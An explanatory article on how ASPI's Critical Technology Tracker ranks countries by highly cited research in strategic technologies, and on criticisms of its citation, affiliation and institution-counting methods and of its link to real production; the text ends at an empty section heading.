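# The Critical Technology Tracker: how it ranks countries by cited research, and the criticism of its method

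## How the tracker turns research papers into country rankings

The Critical Technology Tracker is an online database that ranks countries, universities and companies by their research in technologies that governments consider strategically important, such as electric batteries, machine learning, quantum computing and drones. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched it in March 2023. For each technology, ASPI takes the 10% of recent papers that other papers cite most and ranks countries by how much of that 10% their researchers wrote. China now ranks first in 69 of the 74 technologies.

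The Australian government set up ASPI in 2001 and still paid part of its costs, through the Department of Defence, when the tracker appeared. Most of the money for the first edition came from the United States. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), the report that accompanied the launch, names as funders the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group concerned with technological rivalry. The report also says that ASPI is independent in its research and editorial judgment. The site was free at first, but ASPI moved its data products to subscriptions in 2025, according to *Funding & Team* (2026), and full access now needs a paid licence. *Research*, ASPI's page of answers for users, lists three technologies that anyone can still view: smart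 materials, supercapacitors, and mesh and infrastructure-independent networks.

The list of technologies has grown along with China's tally. According to ASPI's *Our Reports*, the tracker gained seven technologies in June 2023 and 13 that September, which took the total from 44 to 64. *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) then extended the data back to 2003. ASPI announced the two most recent editions on its commentary site, The Strategist, in *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) and, on 31 March 2026, *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026).

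| Edition | Technologies | Years of papers ranked | Technologies led by China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 44 | 2018–2022 | 37 |
| August 2024 | 64 | 2019–2023 | 57 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 2020–2024 | 66 |
| March 2026 | 74 | 2021–2025 | 69 |

Using two decades of data, Wong Leung and colleagues found that as recently as the papers of 2003 to 2007, the United States ranked first in 60 of the 64 technologies they tracked, and China in three.

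### From a database search to a global share

ASPI draws its papers from the Web of Science Core Collection, Clarivate's subscription database of journals and conference proceedings. It keeps research articles and conference papers and excludes book reviews, letters and retracted work. Gaida and colleagues first considered other kinds of evidence. They found that establishing which country owns a patent is complicated, that venture capital figures were too inconsistent between countries, and that government strategy documents show what governments hope to do more than what they have produced. Publication records follow much the same conventions everywhere, and each Web of Science record includes the citation count and the address of every author's institution, which the method needs. The database does not include classified work or unpublished company research.

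Of the 6.8 million papers behind the 2024 edition, 98.42 percent are in English, as are 99.97 percent of the highly cited ones. ASPI left out China's own citation index, partly because including it would raise the question of why Japanese and Indian databases should stay out. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may slightly understate the performance of China, Japan, Germany and France, so by their account the database's limits do not explain China's lead.

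ASPI then writes a search query for each technology, a string of keywords meant to find the relevant papers and exclude the rest. Engineers often call small satellites "microsatellites", but geneticists use the same word for a repeating stretch of DNA that matters in cancer diagnosis, so a search for the satellites using that word alone would also return many genetics papers. One paper can also belong to several technologies. The December 2025 dataset had more than 9 million records, or 7.7 million after ASPI removed the duplicates.

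Within each technology, ASPI groups the papers by year of publication and marks the top 10 percent of each year, by citation count, as high-impact. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a single cut across all five years would consist mostly of papers from the first two. Grouping by year reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The March 2026 edition includes papers from 2025, and a paper published that December had at most four months to attract citations before ASPI published the ranking, yet it was ranked against papers from January 2025.

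The high-impact group is slightly more than a tenth of the papers because ASPI keeps every paper with the same citation count as the one at the cutoff. In the 2023 edition, the group contained 240,702 of 2,237,787 papers, or 10.8 percent. In advanced explosives and energetic materials, a much smaller field, it reached 12.3 percent.

ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) then divides the credit for each high-impact paper equally among its authors, and divides each author's share equally among the affiliations they list. If a paper has five authors, each receives 0.2 of the credit. If three of them work at Chinese universities, one works at an American university, and the fifth lists one affiliation in each country, China receives 0.7 and the United States receives 0.3.

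- China receives 3 × 0.2 from its three authors and 0.1 from the fifth, which makes 0.7.
- The United States receives 0.2 from its own author and 0.1 from the fifth, which makes 0.3.

If each country got full credit for every paper its researchers worked on, China and the United States would both score 1 for this paper, and international collaborations would count double. If ASPI counted authors instead, a paper with dozens of authors would outweigh many papers by small teams. Under fractional credit, every paper counts for a total of one. Gaida and colleagues also cite research on individual scientists which found that dividing credit this way better predicted who would win a Nobel Prize or join a prestigious society. ASPI assigns credit by the addresses listed on the paper, regardless of each author's nationality or training.

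Finally ASPI adds up each country's credits over five years and divides by the number of high-impact papers in the technology:

global share = (the country's total credits on high-impact papers) ÷ (all high-impact papers in that technology)

The country with the largest global share ranks first. In electric batteries, China had a 68.3 percent share and the runner-up had 10.4 percent, based on papers published from 2019 to 2023.

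### Volume, rate and the H-index

Gaida and colleagues present this measure as one of three "quality metrics" and call it the "proportion of papers in the top 10%". Readers could easily confuse it with the top-10-percent rate, which is the fraction of a country's own papers that reach the top 10%. The two measures can rank the same countries in opposite orders.

Suppose country A publishes 1,000 papers on a technology, of which 120 are high-impact, meaning highly cited, and country B publishes 400, of which 60 are high-impact. A has twice B's share of the world's high-impact papers. But 15 percent of B's papers are high-impact, compared with 12 percent of A's. Both rates are above the worldwide average, which the method fixes at about 10 percent.

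The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

global share = (the country's share of all papers) × (its top-10-percent rate ÷ the worldwide rate)

If the field consists of 5,000 papers, 500 of them high-impact, country A wrote 20 percent of the papers and its high-impact rate is 1.2 times the average, which gives it a global share of 24 percent. Country B wrote 8 percent of the papers at 1.5 times the average, which gives it 12 percent. A country can therefore climb the tracker by writing better-cited papers or by writing more papers of the same standard, and readers can't tell which happened from the ranking alone. The global share is the right number for finding where most of the world's well-cited work on batteries takes place, but it is a poor guide to how good a typical Chinese or American battery paper is. In March 2026 The Strategist described the tracker as a measure of the "intensity"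 of a country's research efforts, which is a more accurate word for this calculation than "quality".

ASPI's second measure is the H-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch devised in 2005 to score individual researchers. It is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. A country whose top three papers have 1,000, 5 and 3 citations, and whose other papers have none, has an H-index of 3, because three papers have at least 3 citations each. The paper with 1,000 citations adds no more to the score than the one with 3, and the uncited papers add nothing, however many there are.

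The H-index does not correct for volume, though. A country that publishes more has more chances to place papers high on the list, and Gaida and colleagues call the index a combined measure of quantity and impact. It also favors the older papers in each five-year window, since ASPI doesn't calculate it year by year. ASPI uses it mainly as a cross-check. If the top two countries swap places depending on the measure, ASPI regards the race as too close to call. More often, ASPI found the same clear leader on both measures.

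### The monopoly-risk rating

Alongside each ranking, ASPI rates the technology monopoly risk as low, medium or high. The rating depends on how many of the world's top ten institutions are in the leading country and on the size of that country's lead, which is its global share divided by that of the second-placed country. A high rating requires at least eight of the ten institutions and at least a threefold lead. A medium rating requires at least five institutions and at least a twofold lead. All other technologies are rated low.

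The data for 2019 to 2023 from Wong Leung and colleagues show how the double test works:

| Technology | Leading country's institutions in the top ten | Lead over second place | Rating under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric batteries | 10 | 6.6 times | High |
| Machine learning | 9 | 2.4 times | Medium |
| Photovoltaics | 7 | 3.4 times | Medium |
| Genomic sequencing and analysis | 9 | 1.6 times | Low |

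Machine learning and photovoltaics each met only one of the two requirements for a high rating. The lead in machine learning was too small, and photovoltaics had too few top institutions in one country. Genomic sequencing rated low even though nine of its top ten institutions were in one country. By March 2026, machine learning had a high rating. The number of technologies with a high rating, all of them led by China, rose from eight in the first edition to 24 in August 2024, 33 in December 2025 and 41 in March 2026.

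The institution test depends on what ASPI counts as one institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has more than 100 institutes but counts as one. In 2023 ASPI also treated the University of California's ten campuses as one institution and India's 23 Institutes of Technology as another, but in 2024 it split both groups into their members. These choices don't affect a country's global share, but they can change how many of the ten places it holds. Grouping also affects the second test. If the European Union counts as one country, it often takes second place, which shrinks the leader's margin and, as Wong Leung and colleagues point out, can alter the rating.

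The "monopoly" rating measures the concentration of journal papers, and "monopoly" is a strong word for that. ASPI offers the rating as a leading indicator of dominance in working technology, but calculates it without data on factories, patents or sales.

### Secret queries, small samples and the list of technologies

ASPI does not publish its search terms because, it says, countries, organizations or individuals who knew them could manipulate later editions. Researchers who knew the keywords for a small field could add them to the abstracts of well-cited papers from a neighboring field, and in the smallest technologies a few such papers would be enough to change the leader. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside ASPI from rerunning the searches or checking for errors like the microsatellite problem. If an outsider writes a different query and gets different results, there is no way to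 tell which query is at fault.

ASPI revised its queries for the 2024 edition, and comparing that edition with the previous one shows how much the queries matter. Gaida and colleagues gave China 39.3 percent of high-impact papers in photovoltaics for 2018 to 2022, while Wong Leung and colleagues gave it 31.1 percent for 2019 to 2023. The two periods share four years, so if the field produced roughly the same number of papers each year, replacing 2018 with 2023 could cause a fall of that size only if China's share was some 40 points lower in 2023 than in 2018. Chinese solar research had no such decline, so the new search terms are the more likely cause. In advanced aircraft engines, China's share rose from 48.5 to 63.1 percent, and the monopoly risk rating rose from medium to high. Wong Leung and colleagues count this among their more worrying findings, but they also state that the ratings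 reflect improved search terms and cleaner institution names as well as newer data. China stayed well ahead of other countries in both technologies. Its rank was therefore more stable than its percentages, and a change in a percentage between those two editions is weak evidence of a change in research.

Some of the datasets are also very small. In the 2023 edition, machine learning had 56,602 high-impact papers, while space launch systems had 95. The United States led in space launch with 19.67 percent to the runner-up's 18.24, a gap of about 1.4 papers. A year later ASPI listed space launch among China's new gains, at 22.8 percent to 19.0. No year in that dataset had more than 27 high-impact papers, so the new lead was five papers at most. The tables give no margin of error for these shares.

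Gaida and colleagues considered counting only the top 1 percent of papers, a stricter test that other studies use, but rejected it because some technologies would have had too few papers left. Space launch would have had about nine. Wong Leung and colleagues also warn that in the data from the 2000s, a single paper in a small, newly emerging field could have made the difference between 20th place and second. Small numbers matter little where the gap is wide. Hypersonic detection and tracking is also a tiny field, but China's share was 72.9 percent and the runner-up's was 13.2 percent, so a handful of papers would not change the leader. Close rankings are more doubtful, even in larger fields. The first edition put China ahead in quantum sensors by 23.70 percent to 23.27 percent. The 2024 report lists quantum sensors as a new Chinese gain, which makes sense only if a revision in between had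 given another country the lead.

China's headline count of 69 leads in 74 technologies also depends on which technologies are on the list. ASPI took its first 44, with minor changes, from a list that the Australian government published in August 2022, and it consulted other governments about which to cover first. It chose the ten additions of December 2025 after reviewing the technology strategies of Australia and its allies. These are reasonable ways to identify what governments worry about, but they don't produce a neutral sample of technology. Between August 2024 and December 2025, China's count rose from 57 to 66. Eight of the nine extra leads were in technologies new to the list, and only one, in small satellites, was taken from another country. The later rise from 66 to 69 happened without any change to the list, when China overtook the United States in natural language processing,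 genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The Strategist describes the earlier American lead in all three as narrow.

The number of technologies a country leads also depends on how finely the list divides each field. The 2024 edition had 13 entries for advanced materials and manufacturing, including coatings, smart materials and nanoscale materials, and China led in all of them. Biotechnology had seven entries, and the United States led in three. A list that merged some of the materials entries and split some of the biotechnology ones would have given China a lower count from the same papers. Each entry also counts equally, whatever the margin, so China's lead in gravitational-force sensors, at 20.9 percent to 20.8, added as much to its total as its wider lead in batteries.

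None of this overturns the overall result. China's 69 leads would fall below half of the list only if 65 more technologies were added, all led by other countries.

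## Whether citations and author addresses show who does the best research

The tracker ranks countries by research quality only if heavily cited papers are good papers and an author's address shows which country deserves the credit. Critics have challenged both assumptions, and ASPI concedes part of their criticism.

### Self-citation and the influence of journals

Marina Yue Zhang (2023), of the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, published a critique a month after the launch. She argued that including self-citations in citation rankings favors large organizations, presumably because they have more people who can cite their work. She also thought ASPI gave too little weight to the influence of journals and authors, and so might undervalue groundbreaking research.

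Gaida and colleagues called self-citation "a known limitation" of citation analysis but said it "can be legitimate", as when a team builds on its own earlier experiment. That is more guarded than Zhang's account, in which ASPI asserts that self-citations are legitimate. Gaida and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers tend to cite their compatriots, which "will boost citation rates for countries publishing a large volume of papers". China is the obvious example. ASPI and Zhang therefore agree on the direction of the error, but neither estimated its size.

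Zhang's point about journals is weaker. ASPI already gives journals some weight, because it counts only citations from the Core Collection, whose journals Clarivate selects, and not those from Clarivate's regional indexes. If it scored papers by the prestige of their journals, a paper would get credit for the reputation of other papers in the same journal. Zhang adds that other methods, such as studying which papers researchers cite together, put the United States well ahead of China in many fields, but she gives no figures.

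### How much home bias inflates China's citations

The best measurement of home bias comes from the economists Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025). In *Paper tiger?*, they took 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021 and traced the 202 million citations to them from papers in Web of Science.

A large country will cite itself often even if its researchers ignore nationality, so the economists needed a benchmark. If nationality made no difference, a country that writes 15 percent of the world's papers should supply about 15 percent of the citations to any country's work, including its own. Home bias is the excess over that figure:

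home bias = (share of a country's citations that come from home) − (the country's share of all papers)

Chinese papers received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, which wrote about 15 percent of all papers. The difference, 42.3 percentage points, is China's home bias. India and Iran each had a home bias of 23.2 points, and the United States had one of 15.9. China had the largest bias in 18 of 20 fields. Its bias was 28.5 points for papers published in 2000 and has grown since, and neither distance nor language explains it.

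Qiu and colleagues then scaled each country's home citations down to the benchmark. After this correction, a Chinese citation of a Chinese paper counts for about a quarter of a citation, and an American citation of an American paper counts for a little over half. China drops from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

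Those ranks don't apply to the tracker's five-year window, because they cover two decades in which China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1 percent to 25.8 percent.

Correcting for home bias removes 42.3 percent of China's citations and 15.9 percent of America's. If citation counts follow the skewed, lognormal distribution that Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2023) use to simulate them in *Rank analysis of most cited publications, a new approach for research assessments*, discounts of this size would cut China's lead over the United States in high-impact papers roughly in half. China would still rank first in all 41 technologies that ASPI rates as a high monopoly risk, because its lead there is more than threefold, but many of them would lose that rating. Where the lead is less than double, home bias could decide which country ranks first. This rough estimate applies one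 average discount to every field, which is probably too small for materials science and chemistry, where China's home bias is among its largest. Those fields also include some of its widest leads, such as 11.6 to 1 in coatings in the 2024 edition.

The full correction may also be too harsh. A country's home share rises when its own researchers cite it too much, but also when foreigners cite it too little. An earlier paper on chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), found that Chinese articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries, and that a gap of 28 percent remained after controlling for quality. If American chemists overlook good Chinese work, discounting its Chinese citations as well penalizes it twice. However, *Paper tiger?* reports that in countries with a strong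 home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic, which suggests that some home citations have little to do with the content of the work.

Researchers outside China also tend to cite their compatriots. Bornmann, Adams and Leydesdorff (2018), in *The negative effects of citing with a national orientation*, found that German and Dutch papers were less likely to be among the world's most-cited 1 percent if they cited domestic research, possibly because researchers there cite compatriots too readily. They found no such pattern in Britain.

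In ASPI's 2024 report, Wong Leung and colleagues respond to the objection by accepting that professional networks can inflate citations ("clubbing"). They say this is one reason they chose Web of Science, which selects its journals strictly, and left out the Chinese and Russian citation databases. Leaving those out probably removes many home citations. But Qiu and colleagues found the 42.3-point bias inside Web of Science, among articles in leading English-language journals, so ASPI's precaution doesn't solve the problem.

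### Breakthroughs and the 10 percent cut

Even if citations were unbiased, the top 10 percent might not be selective enough to identify the best research. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito, who study citation statistics in Madrid, cite estimates that only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of papers are breakthroughs. ASPI's first edition included 88,362 papers on electric batteries and classed 9,270 of them as high-impact. By those estimates, about 9 to 18 of the battery papers were breakthroughs, so most of the high-impact ones must be useful but more ordinary work.

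ASPI rejected a top 1 percent cut because it would leave too few papers in small technologies, which is a sound statistical reason. Even a 1 percent cut would be far looser than the estimates of how rare breakthroughs are. A broad cut could also stand in for a strict one if countries ranked the same under both.

Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito have a rule for when this should happen. If all of a country's research aims to advance knowledge, and a fraction *r* of its papers reaches the world's top 10 percent, then about *r*² should reach the top 1 percent, *r*³ the top 0.1 percent, and so on. The table applies the rule to the two imaginary countries from the previous section, A, with 12 percent of its 1,000 papers in the top 10 percent, and B, with 15 percent of its 400.

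| Cut | Country A's papers | Country B's papers | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 120 | 60 | 2.0 times |
| Top 1% | 14.4 | 9.0 | 1.6 times |
| Top 0.1% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 times |
| Top 0.01% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.0 times |

Country A's larger output doubles its score at ASPI's top 10 percent cutoff but gives it almost no advantage in breakthroughs. The order of real countries can also reverse between these two levels. *Research assessment by percentile-based double rank analysis* (2017) gives France 112,965 papers in the top 10 percent and Canada 100,307. At the top 0.01 percent, its extrapolated figures are 114 for Canada and 103 for France.

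China's position has also depended on how highly cited a paper must be to count. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2022), in *The extreme upper tail of Japan's citation distribution reveals its research success*, compared 15 countries in 13 broad research areas, using only papers whose authors all worked in one country. In 2012 China had 57 percent as many top-10-percent papers as the United States. From 2008 to 2017 it had 33 percent as many in the top 1 percent, and 12 percent as many among the 500 most cited papers (15 to 130). These figures predate much of China's rise, so they are weak evidence of who leads now. But they show that a 10 percent threshold can overstate the standing of a country with a large output, and ASPI's rankings offer no stricter threshold for comparison.

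The paper's main subject is Japan, which looks weak on standard citation measures even though it won 17 Nobel Prizes between 2000 and April 2023. In 2012, 5.9 percent of Japan's papers were among the 10 percent most cited, below Italy's 7.3 percent and close to India's 5.3 percent. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito think Japan does strong frontier research alongside much incremental industrial work that few people cite. Japan ranked sixth among the 500 most cited papers.

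This argument counts more against the top-10-percent rate than against the tracker. Rarely cited papers lower a country's rate but not its number of high-impact papers, and global share depends on that number. Japan came fifth of the 15 countries by number of top-10-percent papers in 2012, close to its place among the 500 most cited. China moved more, from second to fourth. Rarely cited papers therefore don't explain Japan's decline in the tracker, from the top five in ten technologies a decade ago to the top five in three in March 2026.

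### Papers too young to judge

Bibliometric researchers usually wait before counting citations. Bornmann and colleagues required at least three years, and Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito assessed papers from 2014 to 2017 by the citations they received from 2019 to 2022. When ASPI published its March 2026 update, only the papers from 2021 and 2022 had all been out for at least three years, and those from 2025 were at most fifteen months old.

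Few of the newest papers have many citations, so a handful can be enough to put a paper in the top 10 percent for its year. Those citations could come from an author's own follow-up work, or from a few papers by colleagues who knew of the result early. Self-citation and home bias may therefore matter most in the newest papers.

The newest papers also have a large influence on changes in rank. When the window moved from 2020–2024 to 2021–2025, papers from 2025 replaced those from 2020. China took three narrow leads from the United States in that update, and some of them may depend on 2025 papers whose eventual influence is not yet known. The next edition will count the same papers again with another year of citations.

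### Secondary and paid affiliations

Even with a perfect measure of quality, ASPI would have to decide whom to credit for each paper. It uses the addresses researchers list, and a researcher can list more than one. *Which of the world's institutions employ the most highly cited researchers?* (2014) cites a report in *Science* that Saudi universities offered prominent scientists contracts requiring them to list the university as an additional affiliation.

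*A Note on the Ranking of Saudi Arabian Universities based on highlycited.com* (2014) examined a well-known list of highly cited researchers. King Abdulaziz University ranked 24th by the number who gave it as their main affiliation, but first by the number who gave it as a secondary one. *A critical comparative analysis of five world university rankings* (2016) quotes the historian of science Yves Gingras, who called this "traffic in institutional affiliations".

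Fractional credit reduces the benefit a university gets from nominal posts but doesn't remove it, because dividing credit equally gives a nominal post the same weight as a full-time job. *Which of the world's institutions employ the most highly cited researchers?* credited King Abdulaziz University with 160 highly cited researchers when every affiliation counted in full, which ranked it second. When each researcher was divided equally among their affiliations, the total fell by almost exactly half, to 80.28, and the university ranked fourth. Nearly all of the 160 must therefore have had another affiliation.

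Counting only main affiliations works better. *A critical comparative analysis of five world university rankings* reports that doing so substantially reduced the effect in a later version of the researcher list. The addresses on a paper don't show which affiliation is the main one, but ASPI could use the first address listed, as it already does when it tracks researchers' careers.

Secondary affiliations can't explain China's large leads, but they could affect lower positions in the rankings. If one of a paper's five authors adds a second address abroad, that country gets credit for a tenth of the paper. Post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attacks by quantum computers, had 462 high-impact papers in the first edition, and about one percentage point separated fourth place from fifth. Roughly 50 such papers would have closed the gap. In supercapacitors, which had 3,704 high-impact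 papers, gaining one percentage point would take about 370 such papers.

In March 2026 The Strategist reported that King Saud University was among the top ten institutions in three technologies, including supercapacitors. *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025), which investigates anomalies in university publication records, includes King Saud in its study group of 18 universities. A table in the paper shows that the university rose in a global ranking from the 151–200 band in 2018 to 90th in 2024. None of this shows that King Saud bought its places in the tracker, but ASPI's method would not reveal it if it had.

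### Researchers trained abroad and multinational firms

An address shows where a researcher works now, so the country that trained that person gets no credit. ASPI covers training separately in its Talent Tracker, which combines authors' names on papers with the education and job histories that researchers enter in ORCID, an international registry. Gaida and colleagues reported that 21.6 percent of aircraft-engine researchers working in China had done postgraduate study in a country belonging to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. That included 9.8 percent who had studied in the United States, 7.8 percent in Britain and 3.9 percent in Canada. A further 68.6 percent of the researchers had trained in China.

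These percentages come from very few people. ASPI used the top 25 percent of papers for this exercise, a wider group than its high-impact papers, but found complete career histories for only 85 of 2,406 authors worldwide. The published percentages for China are all consistent with a group of 51 people, in which 21.6 percent would be 11 people. Gaida and colleagues also did not establish how many of these people were Chinese nationals returning home and how many were foreigners. The figure supports the claim that some of China's expertise came from abroad, but the group is too small to show how much.

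Whether foreign training should change the ranking depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. If a researcher learned to design turbines in Michigan and now does so in Beijing, China has the laboratory, the students and probably the next result. Crediting China therefore makes sense in a measure of where research takes place, but less sense in a comparison of national education systems.

The Talent Tracker also conflicts with the main ranking. In December 2025 The Strategist reported that the United States employed the largest share of authors behind both the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent of papers in all 74 technologies, although China led in papers in 66 of them. The stricter 1 percent cut can't fully explain the difference, because the United States also led among the top-10-percent authors. The Talent Tracker counts people rather than papers, and it misses everyone without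 a full ORCID record. If researchers in China complete those records less often than Americans do, it will undercount them. The result is a reason for caution about China's lead in talent, but it doesn't overturn the count of papers.

Company papers raise a similar problem because ASPI assigns them to the country where the laboratory is. IBM's American and Swiss laboratories therefore appear as separate institutions, and both tied for 11th place by H-index in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators in the first edition. A paper from the Swiss laboratory counts for Switzerland although IBM is American, and a paper from an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count for China. This rule suits a map of where expertise is located, but it is less suitable for judging which government could restrict a technology, since the parent company's government may have more power over the results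 than the host country's.

In its company rankings, ASPI sometimes credits papers to a company's current owner instead of going by the authors' addresses. Wong Leung and colleagues assign two decades of papers from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney to RTX, the American defense company that now owns it.

### What counts as one institution

The ranking of institutions depends even more on ASPI's choices. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked first in 30 technologies, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the strongest American institution, reached the top ten in eight. But ASPI counts the academy and all its institutes as a single entry, and Gaida and colleagues themselves wrote that having so many institutes gives it "a unique advantage".

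In 2024 ASPI began ranking each University of California campus separately, so a university system that ranked highly in one edition could drop out of the top ten in the next without any change in its research. In the same revision, ASPI merged several of the US National Institutes of Health into one entry but continued to list the US Department of Energy's national laboratories separately.

Wong Leung and colleagues say they wanted to identify the institution that does the actual research, and that this took some judgment. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is one organization with many laboratories, and there are arguments for counting it as one institution or as several. But a ranking that counts it as one and splits up the University of California can't show which of the two does more high-impact research. Fractional credit doesn't solve this, because it divides each paper among addresses,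 and ASPI still has to decide which addresses to count as one institution.

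## Whether a research lead means a lead in working technology

ASPI presents the tracker as a guide to future technology as well as current research. It claims that inventors and companies draw on highly cited research for their patents and products, and it assumes that the country publishing this research is well placed to use it. If both are true, a lead in high-impact papers is a leading indicator of a country's capability, meaning its ability to build, manufacture and deploy a working technology.

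### How often patents cite highly cited papers

Gaida and colleagues take their main figures on papers and patents from *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege, Harhoff and colleagues, 2019). Poege and colleagues ranked about 43 million papers by the citations they received in their first three years, then looked for them in the references of 4.8 million inventions patented in the United States or Europe. Patents cited 80 percent of the top 0.01 percent of papers, more than 60 percent of the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of the top 1 percent. They almost never cited papers from the bottom half.

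Gaida and colleagues quote these figures correctly, but the tracker counts the top 10 percent, and nine in ten of those papers fall outside the top 1 percent. Poege and colleagues don't state a rate for the top 10 percent, but their totals give a range. Patents cited about 2.2 million of the 43 million papers, or 5 percent. Since the bottom half contributed almost nothing, the top half must average about 10 percent. The rate rises with citations, so for the top 10 percent it should lie between 10 and 40 percent. Most papers of the kind ASPI counts were therefore never cited in these patents. The rate may be higher in ASPI's technologies, because the 43 million papers include the social sciences and humanities and the study leaves out inventions patented only in China.

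Patents that build on well-cited science also tend to be more valuable. Poege and colleagues ranked patents by the citation count of the most-cited paper each one referred to. Those in the top tenth received 10.2 citations from later American patents within five years, compared with 4.9 for the bottom tenth and 5.1 for patents that cited no science. About a third of this relationship arises because organizations that use good science also differ in other ways that make their patents valuable.

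Inventors and scientists often cite different papers, however. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) reports that only 18 percent of the 1 percent of papers most cited by patents were also in the top 1 percent by citations from other papers, though that is 18 times what chance would produce. The overlap grows when both groups are widened, which favors ASPI's 10 percent cut. Overall, the link between citations and patents is real, but weaker at the 10 percent threshold than the figures ASPI quotes suggest.

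### Whether the country that publishes research can use it

Anyone can read a published paper, including companies in other countries. Poege and colleagues found that well-cited science was associated with valuable patents even when different people and organizations had produced the science and the patents. This supports ASPI's claim that good research contributes to technology, but it also means that whoever did the research may not be the one who profits from it.

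Zhang called it "equivocation" to treat a lead in research output as dominance in technology. She argued that technological innovation builds up gradually through industrial research, in which China has a short history, and that in semiconductors and pharmaceuticals, established Western firms hold dense groups of patents that slow newcomers down. She also wrote that less than 4 percent of Chinese universities' research output had become industrial capability, a much lower share than in most industrial countries. She gave no source for that figure.

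Even if the figure is right, a country can make up for a low conversion rate by publishing more. China, for example, has 6.6 times as many high-impact battery papers as the runner-up. If China turned 4 percent of its papers into something useful, the runner-up would have to do the same with about 26 percent of its own to match China's output.

Emily Weinstein of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, made a similar objection when ASPI compared China with Australia, Britain and the United States. "Public research output is not at all the same as innovation," she told *Foreign Policy*, and she wanted to see it alongside patents and investment. She also doubted that anyone could say China led in quantum technology, since the technology did not yet fully exist. Research may be the best available evidence for technologies at that stage, but nobody can yet check whether it predicts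 which country will lead in the working technology.

Newer patent research gives ASPI more support. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) examined Chinese patents in technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical and found no decline in quality relative to American ones as their number grew. *Forget DeepSeek. China’s real ‘Sputnik moment’ is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from the same study that universities account for more than a quarter of China's patents in these fields, compared with 3.3 percent in the United States. The institutions that dominate the tracker are therefore also producing inventions. But Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov that few Chinese university patents reach the market and few are filed abroad, which agrees with Zhang's view.

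In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) tested more directly whether Chinese inventors use Chinese science. They searched earlier papers from around the world for the scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents. Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 percent.

Part of that rise must reflect the growth of Chinese science. In the leading journals that Qiu and colleagues studied, China's share of articles grew by almost the same amount between 2000 and 2021, so Chinese inventors may be using Chinese papers roughly in proportion to how many there are. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that the inventor read the paper. Chen and Esposito's results for new ideas, meaning phrases less than about ten years old when they appeared in a Chinese patent, are stronger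 evidence of a home advantage. In 2025, 46 percent of these phrases had first appeared in a Chinese paper, up from 7 percent in 2000.

Countries also differ in how well they turn research into technology. Mosheim's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* describes a report on AI research that found the European Union "struggles to convert research into applied outputs", such as patents. Two countries with the same share of high-impact papers could end up with very different industries.

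### Engines, chips, batteries and drones

Wong Leung and colleagues compare research with production in several technologies, and four of them show how much the relationship varies.

| Technology | High-impact papers, 2019–2023 | Production, as ASPI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced aircraft engines | China first, with 63.1 percent to 7.0 | China is catching up with the United States |
| Advanced chips | China first, with 24.4 percent to 22.5; Taiwan seventh | Taiwan makes about 90 percent |
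| Electric batteries | China first, with 68.3 percent to 10.4 | China made 77 percent in 2022 |
| Drones and collaborative robots | China first, with 38.4 percent to 10.3 | China makes 90 percent of the commercial drones used in the United States |

The ten leading institutions in aircraft engine research are all Chinese, and the top one belongs to the Chinese military. For papers published from 2003 to 2007, the top two were NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Yet *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a *Nature* news article (You, 2025), quotes David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project as saying that Chinese engines still don't match the best American and European ones for performance, reliability or durability. Lin's organization helped pay for the first edition of the tracker, so this is not a hostile critic's view. Gaida and colleagues themselves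 point out that building a reliable engine takes practical knowledge that engine researchers may not have, and that China relied on American and Swedish companies for the steel in its high-performance engine bearings.

Taiwan is the opposite case, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but ranks behind India in research on them. TSMC, which makes most of Taiwan's advanced chips, ranks 20th among institutions. The Netherlands fell from second place in 2003–2007 to 20th in 2019–2023, even though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Wang Yanbo, a science policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, told You that China is more likely to lead in new technologies than in established ones such as chips, where other countries are already ahead.

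China leads in both battery research and battery production, but that doesn't show the research came first. The Chinese government decided more than 20 years ago to make the country a world leader in electric vehicles, and it reportedly spent US$29 billion on subsidies and tax incentives for the industry between 2009 and 2022. This policy could have led to both the factories and the papers. American and Japanese researchers pioneered the lithium-ion battery in the 1980s, but China now makes most of these batteries.

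The drone comparison is imprecise because ASPI's category covers machines that cooperate with little human direction, while the production figure covers commercial drones in one country's market. A company can sell millions of camera drones without knowing how to make them fly as a swarm.

### Classified and corporate research

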